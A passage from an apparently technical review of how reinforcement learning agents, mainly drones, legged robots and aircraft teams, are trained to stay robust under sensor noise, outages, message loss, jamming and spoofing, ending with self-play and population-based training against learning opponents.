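Miki, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Learning robust perceptive locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild*, used two curricula to train a four-legged robot. One kept adjusting the simulated terrain so that it stayed difficult but passable. The other multiplied the size of the random variations by a factor c, which rose towards 1 by the rule

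c(k+1) = c(k)^d

with d between 0 and 1. If c starts at 0.1 and d is 0.9, the variations reach 45% of full size after 10 steps and 76% after 20, so most of the increase comes early. A curriculum can also be combined with worst-case training. Panda and colleagues adapted a drone's policy to adversarial disturbances in this way before testing it on GNSS spoofing.

### Noise, bias, delay and outages

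Simulators can degrade the agent's observations as well as its surroundings. Noise is a random error that changes with every reading, and an agent can reduce it by averaging. A hundred independent position errors of about 10 metres average out to about 1 metre. A bias of 10 metres is the same in every reading, so averaging does not reduce it, and only a different sensor can reveal it. Miki and colleagues trained a robot with both. In 60% of runs its terrain map had ordinary noise, in 30% it had large offsets like those from a drifting position estimate, and in 10% the noise was so large that the map was useless.

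Delayed data look normal even though they are out of date. In *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides*, Conrad, Panda and colleagues (2026) simulate this for a drone that must avoid other aircraft. The simulator randomly sets how often traffic data refresh on each flight. Between refreshes, the policy keeps receiving the old data, along with their age. A separate random process sometimes blanks the traffic data altogether, and the destination signal also disappears from time to time. Rewards still depend on the true positions, so poor data make the task harder without changing its goal.

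According to *MEMBOT* (2025), only a limited number of studies focus mainly on complete sensor outages, and most test noise without modelling failures that persist over time. In *Dynamic Plasma Shape Control with Arbitrary Sensor Subsets*, Sorokin, Stokolesov and colleagues (2026) trained a controller to shape the plasma in a fusion device despite persistent outages. At the start of each simulated run, each of 114 magnetic sensors had a 30% chance of failing for the entire run. The simulator replaced a failed sensor's readings with that sensor's average value and gave the controller no list of which sensors had failed. The trained controller performed almost as well as one trained specifically for the device's actual broken sensors, and it then controlled the plasma in two manoeuvres on the physical machine.

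That result carries over only partly to aircraft. With 114 sensors measuring the same magnetic field, the working ones can largely make up for the failed ones. The survey aircraft may have one GNSS receiver and one camera, and no training can recover information that neither provides. The simulated failures also lasted the whole run, so the controller was never trained on a sensor failing partway through.

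Removing sensors at random during training can also do harm. Shikada, Osamura and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Modality Dropout for Real-Robot Manipulation Robust to Intermittent Vision Loss*, tested a two-armed robot that had learned six tasks by imitating demonstrations. The robot succeeded in 14 of 30 trials normally and in 2 of 30 when its vision cut out intermittently. They also trained a version that repeatedly lost whichever sense it relied on most, with a penalty for depending on any one sense. This version succeeded in 15 of 30 trials under vision loss. A version that lost senses at random, without the penalty, failed at many tasks even when its vision worked. The two versions differed in both the targeting and the penalty, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

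### Memory, and learning from a better-informed teacher

When the current reading is missing or wrong, the useful evidence lies in earlier readings. A recurrent network carries a set of numbers z from one step to the next and updates them with each observation:

z(t) = F(z(t − 1), o(t))

The policy then chooses its action based on z. Training determines what z records, and z can approximate the belief in a partially observable Markov decision process. This memory could let the survey aircraft detect the sudden jumps in position that Zhang and colleagues' agents miss.

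Giving a policy more history doesn't always help. Ferede and colleagues gave their drone policy its last few actions or states and found no clear improvement, which they call unexpected. This may be because their drones always had accurate position and speed data, so the policy had less to infer from its history.

Learning to remember and learning the task at the same time can also be slow. Miki and colleagues therefore trained two policies in turn. The first, the teacher, learned by reinforcement learning with information that only a simulator can supply: the exact terrain, the friction under each foot and the forces on the body. The second, the student, received degraded readings and had a recurrent memory. Supervised learning adjusted the student to reduce the sum of two errors:

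(student's action − teacher's action)² + (student's reconstruction − true state)²

The first term teaches the student what to do, and the second trains its memory to represent the terrain accurately. The training runs followed the student's own actions, so it also learned how to continue after its mistakes.

When the researchers covered the physical robot's sensors, it bumped into the first stair, revised its estimate of the ground and climbed. It also completed a 2.2-kilometre mountain hike without falling. But Miki and colleagues describe a weakness relevant to planning, in which the policy assumes that the ground continues across gaps in the map, so the robot may step off a cliff. The robot had learned to act without information, but not to slow down or probe the ground when information was missing. Imitation may contribute to this, since a teacher that knows the true state never needs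 to check it and so never demonstrates checking.

*ARMOR* (Dash, Chan and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to a drone controller under sensor attack. The teacher received the identity of the corrupted sensor and the size and duration of the false signal. The student learned to reproduce the teacher's internal summary of the situation using the previous 200 time steps of sensor data. In simulation, the student completed 83% to 94% of missions, depending on which of five sensors was under attack. A controller trained with Pinto and colleagues' learned disturber completed 78% to 92%, after about twice as much training.

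The gap was much wider when the attack was new. After training on false GPS signals alone, ARMOR completed 60% of missions with a corrupted gyroscope, while the controller trained with a disturber completed none. This is good evidence that an optimised attacker can prepare an agent too narrowly. However, Dash and colleagues tested only one simulated drone model and studied flight control, not planning.

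### Flying without satellite navigation

*Vision-Guided Outdoor Flight and Obstacle Evasion via Reinforcement Learning* (Dutta, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) combines most of these techniques in a drone that flies around obstacles without GNSS, estimating its position from camera images and motion sensors. Its policy has a recurrent memory. During training, the simulator added noise to positions, depth images and movements, varied the drone's mass by 10%, and delayed its responses. In the first stage, the policy earned extra reward for staying near a path that a conventional planner had computed from a complete map. The second stage removed this reward and mixed in progressively harder obstacles. In simulation, the two stages together gave a higher success rate than either alone.

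A drone about ten times as heavy as the simulated one made 18 outdoor flights without GNSS, and all of them counted as successes. But a flight counted as a success if the drone stopped within 1 metre of its goal according to its own position estimate, which sometimes drifted by up to 3 metres. Measured by tape, the drone stopped 2.27 metres from its goal on average, compared with 0.81 metres in six further flights with GNSS. The training taught the drone to avoid obstacles despite a poor position estimate, but it didn't improve the estimate.

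*Localization Is Sufficient for GPS-Denied Aerial Navigation* (2026) goes further and argues that working out the aircraft's position is the main constraint on flights to a goal over open terrain. Its system tracks several possible positions and discards each one when the ground below stops matching it. Four standard methods of flying detours to gather more information brought no benefit on either test set. If this is right, the survey aircraft would gain more from a better position estimator than from a more broadly trained planner, at least where there are few obstacles.

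Dutta and colleagues also found a limit in the planning itself. In simulation, the success rate fell from 98.9% at a top speed of 3 metres per second to 87.8% at 6 metres per second, partly because the policy's memory was too weak for it to back out of a dead end and take another route. *Quadrotor Navigation using Reinforcement Learning with Privileged Information* (2025) reports similar trouble in mazes, though its drone completed 20 real flights without a collision.

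### Training a coordinator on more than one kind of fire

Most of this evidence comes from single vehicles. *Brittle by Design* (Çetinkaya, Khodadadian and Topcu, October 2026), a Virginia Tech study, tested varied training on mission planning for a group. In the study, a coordinator directs five seaplanes and five electric aircraft against a simulated wildfire. Every ten minutes it gives each aircraft one of 17 tactics, which specify what to protect, how to follow the fire and how to drop water. Each aircraft then picks its own targets.

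The score for a mission starts at 1. It falls by the average of four kinds of damage (burnt area, cost, emissions and casualties), each measured as a share of the worst possible, and by a further 1 if the fire escapes the region. The researchers trained one coordinator on a model of the Palisades area in California, one on a harder imaginary fire in the Pyrenees, and one on both. Each trained on 150,000 simulated missions, with fires starting at random points. The researchers then tested all three coordinators on the same 1,000 new fires in each place, including a third, the Greek island of Salamis, that none of them had trained on.

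| Coordinator | Palisades | Pyrenees | Salamis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on Palisades | 0.972 | −0.113 | 0.381 |
| Trained on Pyrenees | 0.943 | 0.017 | 0.785 |
| Trained on both | 0.973 | 0.018 | 0.824 |
| Fixed rule | 0.853 | −0.088 | 0.588 |
| Random tactics | 0.860 | −0.122 | 0.420 |

In the Pyrenees, the coordinator trained on Palisades was statistically no better than random tactics. It contained 6.2% of fires, against 5.5% for random tactics and 15.5% for the coordinator trained on the Pyrenees. On Salamis it scored below both random tactics and the fixed rule, which always sent the seaplanes to protect towns and the electric aircraft to protect water sources. Çetinkaya and colleagues suggest that Palisades was too easy for the coordinator to learn much, since even random tactics contained 88% of the fires there.

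Variety within one place mattered too. A coordinator trained on a single starting point in the Pyrenees scored 0.927 on that fire but −0.069 when fires started elsewhere in the same small area. Training order also made a difference. A coordinator that used half its training budget on Palisades and then half on the Pyrenees averaged 0.467 across the two, compared with 0.495 for the one that trained on both together. It may have partly forgotten the first place while learning the second, which is a reason to keep some easy cases throughout a curriculum.

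The study is weaker evidence for variety as such. Averaged over the two training locations, the coordinator trained on Palisades scored 0.429, the one trained on Pyrenees 0.480 and the one trained on both 0.495. Training on the harder Pyrenees fire alone therefore gave about three quarters of the improvement, which supporters of worst-case training could fairly cite as evidence for their approach. The remaining gap is small. The statistical tests compare results across fires, so they don't measure how much the scores would change if the researchers retrained each coordinator.

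The coordinator trained on both places still scored much worse in conditions outside its training range. In hotter, drier and windier weather in Palisades, its score fell from 0.973 to 0.380. It stayed ahead of the fixed rule, which fell to 0.148. Ten aircraft may not have been able to contain some of these fires, whatever tactics they used.

The study's most serious limit for contested missions is that every coordinator had perfect, real-time information and every aircraft followed its orders. The study tested unfamiliar fires, but not jammed receivers or lost messages. Salamis is also only one unfamiliar location and is moderately difficult, and the fixed rule is a simple substitute for an experienced human coordinator.

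### Counting the worst runs

*Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments* (2022) argues that optimising the average can be unacceptable when an agent must perform well in situations that contribute little to that average. If jamming affects 2% of simulated flights, the short survey route averages 98.4 and the long one 79.8. Domain randomisation therefore trains the agent to take the short route, even though the result is very bad on one flight in fifty.

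Risk-weighted objectives answer this without giving up the varied simulations. The usual one is conditional value at risk, or CVaR, which is the average return over the worst fraction q of runs. With q at 5%, the short route's worst runs consist of the 2% with jamming, which return 20, and another 3% that return 100:

(0.02 × 20 + 0.03 × 100) / 0.05 = 68

The same calculation for the long route gives (0.02 × 70 + 0.03 × 80) / 0.05 = 76, so the agent now prefers the long route. Above q = 7%, the average includes enough ordinary flights that the agent prefers the short route again.

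*Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that maximising CVaR is equivalent to worst-case training against an adversary with one budget for the whole run, rather than a new budget at each step. In the survey example, the adversary can make any kind of run up to 1/q times as likely. With q at 5%, it can raise the jamming rate from 2% to 40%, above the break-even rate of 29%. The objective is the ordinary average at q = 100%, where the adversary can change nothing, and depends only on the worst runs as q approaches zero.

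The developer must still choose q, and a small q means training requires many more runs, because at 1% only ten in every thousand count towards the objective. CVaR also can't correct for what the simulator leaves out. If GNSS never fails in the simulated worlds, the short route returns 100 in every run and ranks first at every value of q.

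## Training teams to keep working when communications fail

Çetinkaya and colleagues' wildfire teams always received information and orders, but jamming, distance and terrain can cut these off. Each team member sees only part of the scene and may have learned to rely on the others for the rest, so losing contact causes a problem that a lone aircraft doesn't have.

Suppose two survey aircraft are photographing a coastline in strips, and each broadcasts a list of the strips it has finished. If every broadcast arrives during training, they can easily learn to fly to the nearest strip on neither list, without learning to estimate where the other has probably gone. When the radio fails, each aircraft stops receiving updates to its partner's list and photographs strips its partner has already covered.

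*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Communication-Constrained Priors* (2025) measured this dependence on several small simulated tasks. In one, each agent knows its partner's destination but not its own. Agents trained with perfect links earned an average reward of 51.0 when tested with perfect links and 4.0 when messages got through only at very short range.

### Training together, acting apart

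Most work on cooperating agents uses centralised training with decentralised execution. When training each agent, the algorithm can use any information in the simulator, including the other agents' policies, but afterwards the agent must act on its own history alone (*An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, 2024). Fully central control, by contrast, assumes fast, free and perfect communication during execution (*An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution*, 2024).

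*Deep Reinforcement Learning* denotes the policy of aircraft i by πᵢ(aᵢ | oᵢ), which chooses the aircraft's action aᵢ from its own observation oᵢ. A second network, the critic, estimates the value V(s) of the true state s, which no single aircraft can observe. Developers use the critic only to improve the training signal and discard it before the team flies.

To see why it helps, suppose aircraft A chooses a good route in a run where aircraft B starts with a weak battery and has to turn back. The team's return is low. An algorithm with access only to A's observations would make A's good route less likely. The critic receives B's battery level too, so its estimate for that run is already low, and A's route doesn't get the blame. A common training signal is the advantage:

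A = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here r is the team's reward for the step and s′ is the next state. A positive advantage means the step went better than the critic predicted, and training makes the actions taken in that step more likely.

This arrangement removes the central controller but not necessarily the need for messages. The observation oᵢ may include messages from teammates, and if every message arrives during training, the policy can come to depend on them. Some designs avoid this by giving the agents no messages at all. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning for Collaborative UAV Relay Networks under Jamming Attacks*, trained five relay drones that act only on local observations. Losing communication between the drones can't disrupt such a team's decisions, but the drones also can't use what their teammates have seen.

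### Dropping messages during training

Communications dropout lets agents exchange messages but randomly deletes some of them during training, so the policy must learn to act without them. *Message-Dropout* (2019) introduced the method. In the 2025 experiments, agents trained with 20% dropout on the destination task scored 54.4 with perfect links and 52.8 in the short-range condition, which had cut the other agents' score to 4.0. On a second task, dropout training lowered the score with perfect links from 75.9 to 70.3 but raised the short-range score from 1.5 to 68.7.

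The best dropout rate varies by task. Agents trained with 80% dropout scored only 38.0 on the destination task even with perfect links, perhaps because messages arrived too rarely for them to learn to use them. On another task, in the short-range condition, agents trained with 50% and 80% dropout scored −7.7 and −6.8, much better than the −27.3 scored by agents trained with 20%. The spreads in these results are often as large as the averages, so only the large differences deserve much weight.

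A rising loss rate is meant to avoid having to choose between a low rate and a high one. Jiang (2026), in *UC-PSRO*, used the schedule

p(u) = 0.6 × min(u/200, 1)

where u counts training updates and p is the chance of losing each link at each step. Training starts with perfect links, so the agents can learn what messages are worth. The loss rate then climbs to 60% over the first 200 updates and stays there for the remaining 400.

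### Old, local or predicted information

A policy trained with dropout must learn its own substitute for a missing message. Designers can also specify one by having the aircraft ignore the silent teammate and use local information, reuse the teammate's last message, or predict the missing message.

*Retrofitting Multi-Agent Systems for Harsh Communication Environments via Latent Dynamics Prediction* (Hu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) compares these options in the game StarCraft II. The researchers trained teams with perfect links, froze the policies, and deleted 90% of messages at random. The table gives the percentage of 1,000 games won on three of the five maps.

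| Map | Perfect links | Ignore lost messages | Reuse last message | Predict lost messages | No messages at all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8m | 81.8 | 74.3 | 76.3 | 79.2 | 51.6 |
| corridor | 57.9 | 13.5 | 16.5 | 52.5 | 6.1 |
| 5m_vs_6m | 39.3 | 8.8 | 0.5 | 30.1 | 2.5 |

On the last map, reusing old messages was worse than having none. A policy that has received only current positions treats an old one as current, so the agents coordinated with teammates who had since moved. Bad predictions are also harmful. When Hu and colleagues filled the gaps with forecasts from the team's own internal model, the win rate on corridor was 8.1%, below the rate for ignoring lost messages.

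Hu and colleagues' predictor, Herald, is an extra network aboard each agent. It keeps a running summary of every teammate's past messages, combines it with the agent's own state and any messages that have just arrived, and outputs a predicted message with a confidence score. They first trained it on 240 recorded games with complete messages, deleting some messages and penalising the difference between the prediction and the original. For a second stage, they collected 240 more games with Herald switched on, because its mistakes change how the team plays and therefore which messages come next. Without this second stage, performance on corridor was 5 percentage points lower.

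Prediction works here because the teammates follow the same known policy, so an agent can infer much of what a partner is doing from its last report. A survey aircraft can predict that its partner has probably finished the third strip, but not that the partner has met unexpected fog and flown home.

Predictors can also learn details that don't affect the task. Kafadar, Özaltun and colleagues (2026), in *Value-Aware Prediction for Robust Multi-Agent Coordination Under Communication Loss*, multiply each prediction error in training by max(0, 1 + A), where A is the advantage. This gives more weight to errors about actions that turned out well than to errors about poor moves the agents are learning to abandon. In one task, one agent can see the target but not its own coordinates, while its partner has the coordinates but can't see the target. With every message lost, the average return was −102.6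 with an ordinary predictor and −37.5 with the weighted one, compared with about −24 with full communication. On two of the five tasks, returns were about the same with no messages as with all of them, so those tasks are poor tests of communication loss.

### Weighing the messages that arrive

A team can also train on limited links from the start. In *Communication-Aware Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative UAV Deployment*, Fan, Shan and colleagues (2026) simulated drones that spread out to cover moving points on the ground. Two drones can exchange messages only if the signal between them is strong enough, which depends on distance and random obstruction. Each drone combines the messages it receives using attention, which gives each message a weight and adds up the weighted contents. The weights depend on the contents of the messages and the drone's own situation, not on signal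 quality, which determines only whether a message arrives.

A team of five drones with limited sensing covered an average of 76% of ten ground points over three training runs. It covered 78% with unlimited links and 65% with messages disabled. Messages also helped the drones divide the work. Only 12% of covered points had more than one drone in range, compared with 19% without messages.

*AgentComm-Bench* (Bansal and Gangwani, 2026) instead weights messages by age. A message that is τ steps old gets a weight proportional to exp(−0.3τ), so one that is five steps old counts about 22% as much as a new one. The weights are then scaled to add up to 1, which weakens the protection against old messages when a jammer silences the whole team and all messages age together. Two messages that are both 20 steps old get a weight of one half each, the same as two new ones. A designer could avoid this by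 including the aircraft's own fresh observations in the same sum, or by letting the total weight shrink with age.

### Dropout training on 25 aircraft

Jiang's study tests communications dropout on a larger team. In the simulation, 25 aircraft must cross a map against an opposing side, and a run succeeds if at least 30% of them (eight aircraft) are at the goal at the same time. Each aircraft's observation includes the direction and distance to the goal, the current rate of message loss, and the states of the nearest teammates it can reach by radio. Messages can pass through any number of intermediate aircraft.

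Jiang trained each learned method five times from different random seeds, the numbers that set the network's starting values and the chance events in training. The table shows the average percentage of successful runs, with the standard deviation across seeds.

| Method | No loss | 25% loss | 50% loss | 75% loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained without dropout | 27 ± 29 | 23 ± 31 | 28 ± 28 | 35 ± 25 |
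| Trained with dropout | 35 ± 31 | 40 ± 30 | 50 ± 29 | 62 ± 27 |
| Combined method | 0 ± 0 | 1 ± 2 | 0 ± 0 | 1 ± 2 |
| Hand-written rule | 100 ± 0 | 100 ± 0 | 100 ± 0 | 100 ± 0 |

Oddly, the teams trained with dropout did better as they lost more messages. Jiang tentatively suggests that training with unreliable links discourages strategies that need tight coordination, and that each aircraft instead learns to head decisively for the goal. That may be a better way to do this task, but it accounts more easily for the benefit of dropout training than for why the same trained policy does worse when its links are restored.

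Another possible reason is the training schedule. The policy trained with perfect links only at the very beginning and spent its last 400 updates at 60% loss, so the tests at 50% and 75% loss were closer to its recent training than the test at zero was. Because the aircraft observe the loss rate, the policy can also behave differently at each rate, and it may have partly forgotten what to do at zero. If so, the rise reflects poor performance with good links more than unusual strength without them. Including some runs with perfect links until the end of training would test this. Forgetting wouldn't explain everything, since the teams trained without dropout also improved slightly at 75% loss.

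Even with a loss rate of 75%, an aircraft with six teammates in range can usually reach at least one of them, and perhaps others through that teammate. The chance that all six links fail in the same step is 0.75⁶, or about 18%.

Results vary so much between seeds that these averages support only limited conclusions. With 75% of messages lost, dropout training is ahead by 27 points, but with five seeds on each side the standard error of that difference is about 16 points. Jiang repeated the comparison with five new seeds. Teams trained with dropout then succeeded in 71% of runs with no messages lost and 89% with 75% lost, compared with 36% and 44% for teams trained without it. The repeat makes a real benefit much more likely, but it also shows how unreliable the training is. Changing the seeds raised the dropout teams' success rate with no messages lost from 35% to 71%, a bigger change than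 any produced by losing messages. A developer would have to train several policies and test each one before choosing which to fly.

The hand-written rule pulls each aircraft towards the goal and pushes it away from threats and nearby teammates. Jiang notes that the rule is given the goal's location, but so are the learned policies, because Jiang added that information after early versions never succeeded. Under the rule, about 85% of aircraft were still flying at the end, much the same as for the teams trained with dropout. Since the rule succeeded every time at every rate of message loss, the task can be done without reliable messages. The study therefore shows that dropout training can help a learned team stop depending on links it doesn't need, but it can't show that the training preserves coordination when the links carry something essential. Such studies should include a simple rule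 for comparison, because 62% would look like a success without one.

The combined method adds self-play and changing priorities to dropout. In self-play, the team trains against an opponent that learns alongside it. The priorities, such as speed or caution, change from run to run so that a commander can later adjust them without retraining. Changing priorities alone kept success between 0% and 4%, so self-play can't be the only cause of the combined method's failure. Reward was still improving slowly when training stopped, so a longer run might do better.

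Jiang also tested whether self-play helped by freezing trained teams and training a new opponent against each. The opponent earned an average reward of 0.24 against the self-play team and −0.39 against a team that had trained only against a fixed script. Lower is better for the team, but the spreads (0.31 and 1.08) are too wide to show which team did better. In an earlier version of the experiment, self-play had roughly a tenfold advantage, which disappeared once Jiang corrected a reward that had led both teams to stay away from the goal.

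Fan and colleagues' coverage task is a better test of whether a team can use poor links well, because the messages clearly matter in that task. Its weakness is that training and testing use the same model of the links. Two other 2026 studies add message loss only at test time. Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *AC-MASAC*, report that a leader and its followers kept a workable formation at about 10–20% loss and held it less precisely beyond that. They credit the attention mechanism with ignoring missing signals, but they give no figures for this test and don't compare the design with a version without attention under message loss. In *Learning Communication-Conditioned Generative Policies for Decentralized Multi-Agent Collision Avoidance* (2026), robots plan a short sequence of actions and revise it whenever messages are available. In tests with four robots, success fell gradually as the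 share of time without communication rose. In one example with no communication for 95% of steps, only one robot finished. So some designs tolerate moderate loss without special training, at least when each robot already has a usable plan.

### Why jamming is not random loss

Most of these experiments delete each message independently. At 50% loss, the chance of missing ten messages in a row is 0.5¹⁰, or about 1 in 1,000. A jammer that stays on blocks all ten, and the next hundred as well. Training with independent deletions therefore gives a team practice with frequent short gaps but almost none with long ones, whatever the average loss rate.

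Researchers can model bursts of message loss by giving each link a good state and a bad state. *CC-OPI* (2026), a study of how drones divide tasks among themselves, uses a version in which a bad link delivers nothing and stays bad for five steps on average. If the link is bad half the time, it still loses 50% of messages on average, but the chance of losing ten in a row is 0.5 × 0.8⁹, or about 1 in 15. That is nearly 70 times the chance when each message is lost independently at the same average rate.

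Published tests often use mild bursts of message loss. Hu and colleagues found that Herald, trained on independent loss, also worked in bursts, but their bursts made the average gap only 1.43 times as long, or about 14 steps instead of 10 at 90% loss. By comparison, a survey aircraft that expects one message a second misses 600 if it flies through a jammed area for ten minutes. In the 2025 experiments on dropout, bursts did much less damage than short communication range, but the paper suggests that its bad periods may have been too brief and its 25-step runs too short to show the full effect. Kafadar and colleagues leave bursts to future work.

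Sending every message twice, a standard remedy for message loss, also helps less when losses come in bursts. If each copy has an independent 80% chance of being lost, the chance of losing both is 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%. Bansal and Gangwani use this method in a navigation task where four agents must learn their destinations from a coordinator, and the second copy raised the share of destinations reached from 10.0% to 21.9%. They report that the advantage persists in bursty channels. But the 64% figure assumes independent losses, and a jammer that blocks the channel throughout will block both copies.

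Real interference also depends on location. An aircraft in a jammed area loses all its links together, so relaying through a neighbour doesn't help, but flying out of the area restores them. Independent dropout can't teach a team to leave a jammed area, because moving doesn't change how likely a link is to fail during training. Jiang's simulation includes fixed zones without communication, but the loss rates in the results cover only the additional random loss.

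Nguyen and colleagues trained relay drones with two fixed sources of interference. The drones first learned to keep well away from both, then moved closer again when this improved the service to vehicles on the ground, a compromise nobody had programmed. The result comes from only one training run. Because the sources never moved and each drone observes its own position, the policy could have memorised where reception was bad instead of learning to recognise interference.

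Training on the pattern of communication loss that agents will face does help when developers know that pattern. The 2025 paper on dropout compared two versions of its method, one trained with 20% random loss and the other with the same distance-related loss used in the test. The second version had the higher average score in all six comparisons. On the destination task at medium range, it averaged 107.5 and the first averaged 73.8, though the spread of each version's scores was about as large as its average.

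An opponent can make matching much harder. *Coordinated Anti-Jamming Resilience in Swarm Networks via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Abolhassani, Erpek and colleagues, 2025) studies jammers that react to the team's transmissions and disrupt selected messages. Message loss then depends on what the team does, and even a 1% loss rate can do great damage if the lost messages are always those that reassign strips.

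### When the message is false

Dropout training teaches a policy what to do when a message is missing. This prepares a team for blocked messages but not for deception, because a false message still arrives and looks normal. *Agent-Based Anti-Jamming Techniques for UAV Communications in Adversarial Environments* (Yang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) includes both spoofing and replays of old messages under deception.

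A team that tolerates lost messages can still fail when messages are outdated or conflicting. In another of Bansal and Gangwani's tasks, four agents combine their maps of detected objects by keeping anything that any agent reports. Losing messages did no harm, because each agent already detected most objects in its own area. With outdated or conflicting reports, accuracy fell from 95.8 to 14.0 on a scale of 100, because one agent's false detection put an object on everyone's map.

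Hu and colleagues tested false messages combined with 90% message loss. The most damaging were calculated to change the receiver's action, which requires the attacker to know the receiver's internal state. Replayed messages did the least harm. Randomly altering 10 of a message's 33 fields sometimes raised the win rate, because the false messages always got through and their 23 accurate fields gave receivers information they would usually have lost.

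Their defence compares each message with what Herald predicted and with what other teammates report, then discards suspicious messages and treats them as lost. This restored much of the performance, even when messages were falsified more often than in training and when the attacker controlled whole teammates. But Hu and colleagues trained a separate checker for each type of false message and used it against that type, so a team relying on this defence would need to know in advance which type its opponent would use.

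## The case for training against opponents that learn

Hu and colleagues trained their checkers against a fixed list of false messages, but an opponent can switch to another kind of deception when one fails. Scripted enemies have the same limitation. An agent that trains against a script learns to beat that script, including its accidental habits, and then has little left to learn. If the simulated enemy also learns, it keeps searching for the agent's remaining weaknesses, and the agent must fix them to keep earning reward.

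In *Learning to Play Air Hockey with Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an agent trained only against a fixed baseline player beat it by an average of 14.5 goals to 0.1. It then lost by 0.7 to 14.3 to an agent with the same configuration that had also trained by self-play, meaning against versions of itself. The researchers had expected the losing agent to be prepared for unfamiliar opponents because it had practised on randomised sequences of play generated by its own learned model. Since the self-play agent was the only unfamiliar opponent, the result is stronger evidence of the weakness of training against a script than of how self-play would do against a third player. *MARSHAL* (2025) reports a similar problem in language models, which did much worse on unfamiliar games after training against fixed expert opponents than after self-play.

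Military simulation is also moving from scripted to adaptive opponents. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) describes this shift in projects such as Gamebreaker, which rely on deep reinforcement learning.

### One jammer and two corridors

Suppose the survey aircraft can reach its site through corridor A or corridor B, and the opponent has a jammer that can cover only one corridor per flight. Each side chooses without knowing the other's choice. The table gives the aircraft's return.

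| | Jammer covers A | Jammer covers B |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft flies A | 20 | 100 |
| Aircraft flies B | 80 | 40 |

The jammer can hold the aircraft to 20 if it always flies A and to 40 if it always flies B, so no fixed choice guarantees more than 40.

Now let the aircraft choose A at random with probability q. Its average return is

20q + 80(1 − q) = 80 − 60q if the jammer covers A

100q + 40(1 − q) = 40 + 60q if the jammer covers B

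Raising q lowers the first figure and raises the second, so the guarantee is highest where they are equal. They are equal when 40 = 120q, or q = 1/3, so an aircraft that flies A one time in three averages 60 whatever the jammer does. No strategy can guarantee more, because a jammer that covers each corridor half the time limits A to (100 + 20)/2 = 60 and B to (80 + 40)/2 = 60. These two mixed strategies form the game's equilibrium.

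The choice must also be unpredictable. A rotation of B, B, A also uses corridor A one time in three, but an opponent who works out the rotation can cover the right corridor every time and hold the average to (40 + 40 + 20)/3, or about 33. Even when the aircraft chooses at random, one flight in six against the half-and-half jammer returns only 20.

If a worst-case attacker could see the route before choosing where to jam, the aircraft could get at most 40, by always flying B. Randomising therefore helps only if the jammer cannot react in time. When nobody is jamming, randomising also does worse than always flying A, averaging about 87 instead of 100.

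### Why simple self-play can go in circles

The corridor game is easy to solve because its table has four entries. A real planning task has far too many possible policies to list, and the simplest substitute is self-play against the opponent's latest version. Both sides improve together, so the opposition starts weak and gets stronger without a designer having to adjust the difficulty. *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* (2026) found that agents that played their current selves in a card game did a few percentage points better than agents that played saved earlier versions or one fixed opponent, and it attributes this result to the gradual increase in difficulty.

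In the corridor game, however, simple self-play may never settle. While the aircraft flies A, the jammer learns to cover A. The aircraft switches to B for a return of 80, the jammer follows and cuts this to 40, and the aircraft goes back to A for 100. Whenever training stops, the aircraft has a preference that a new jammer can exploit. *AlphaStar* (2019), a paper from the AI company DeepMind about an agent that plays StarCraft II, compares this cycle to rock-paper-scissors. It attributes the problem to forgetting, in which an agent keeps improving against its current self but can no longer beat an earlier version.

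Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgilePE*, measured forgetting in a simulation of two small drones, one of which tries to keep the other in view. The test used a copy of the evader saved after 10,000 training updates. The pursuer from that stage kept this copy in view 73% of the time in one training run and 71% in another. The pursuer from the end of training, after about 30,000 updates, kept the same copy in view only 54% and 43% of the time.

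Fictitious self-play reduces forgetting by training the agent against a random sample of all past opponents. In theory, the mixture of all versions trained this way converges to an equilibrium in two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss. In the corridor game, the share of past versions that fly A would approach one third. A prioritised form of the method more often selects opponents that the agent keeps losing to.

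In Tang and colleagues' tests, practice against past opponents didn't always give the best results. With equal training, simple self-play had the best average result in both roles against learned opponents. But a scripted pursuer kept evaders trained by simple self-play in view 12% of the time, compared with 6% for those trained by fictitious self-play and 5% for those trained by its prioritised form. Each method had only two training runs, so the rankings are uncertain.

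### Building a population of opponents

Policy-space response oracles, or PSRO, calculate which past opponents deserve the most practice. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, introduced the method, which repeats four steps:

1. Play every policy on one side against every policy on the other, and record the average returns in a payoff table.
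2. Solve the table for each side's best mixture of policies, as in the corridor calculation.
3. Hold the opponent's mixture fixed and train a new policy to do as well as possible against it. This policy is called a best response. Do the same for the other side.
4. Add the new policies to the table and start again.

Because the opponent's mixture stays fixed, the third step is ordinary reinforcement learning.

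Suppose the aircraft starts with only corridor A and the jammer starts with a script that always covers B. The table then has one entry, a return of 100. The jammer's best response is to cover A, which cuts the return to 20, so that policy is added to the table. The jammer's best mixture is now to cover A every time, and the aircraft's best response is to fly B for a return of 80. Adding B completes the table. Its solution is the one-in-three mixture. Neither side has a response that improves on it, so the process stops.

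Here PSRO listed every option, which is the worst case. Lanctot and colleagues cite evidence that many games need only a small share of the possible strategies. They also show that self-play and fictitious play are versions of the same loop with a simpler second step. Self-play puts all weight on the current opponent, while fictitious play weights every past opponent equally.

One experiment tested whether training against a population helps. Pairs of agents learned a laser-tag game, and each agent was then matched with one from a separate training run. Agents that had trained with only one other agent lost between 34% and 72% of their reward, depending on the map. The loss was between 5.5% and 15% with a faster, approximate form of policy-space response oracles (PSRO), a method that trains each agent against a population of policies. In two other games, where players had little need to react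 to each other, even agents trained with only one other agent lost almost nothing. The benefit of a population therefore depends on how much the right action changes with the other player's behaviour.

### What a dedicated opponent can gain

A fixed policy's exploitability is how much more a dedicated opponent can gain against it than at equilibrium. In the corridor game, exploitability is 60 − 20 = 40 for always flying A, 60 − 40 = 20 for always flying B, and zero for the one-in-three mixture.

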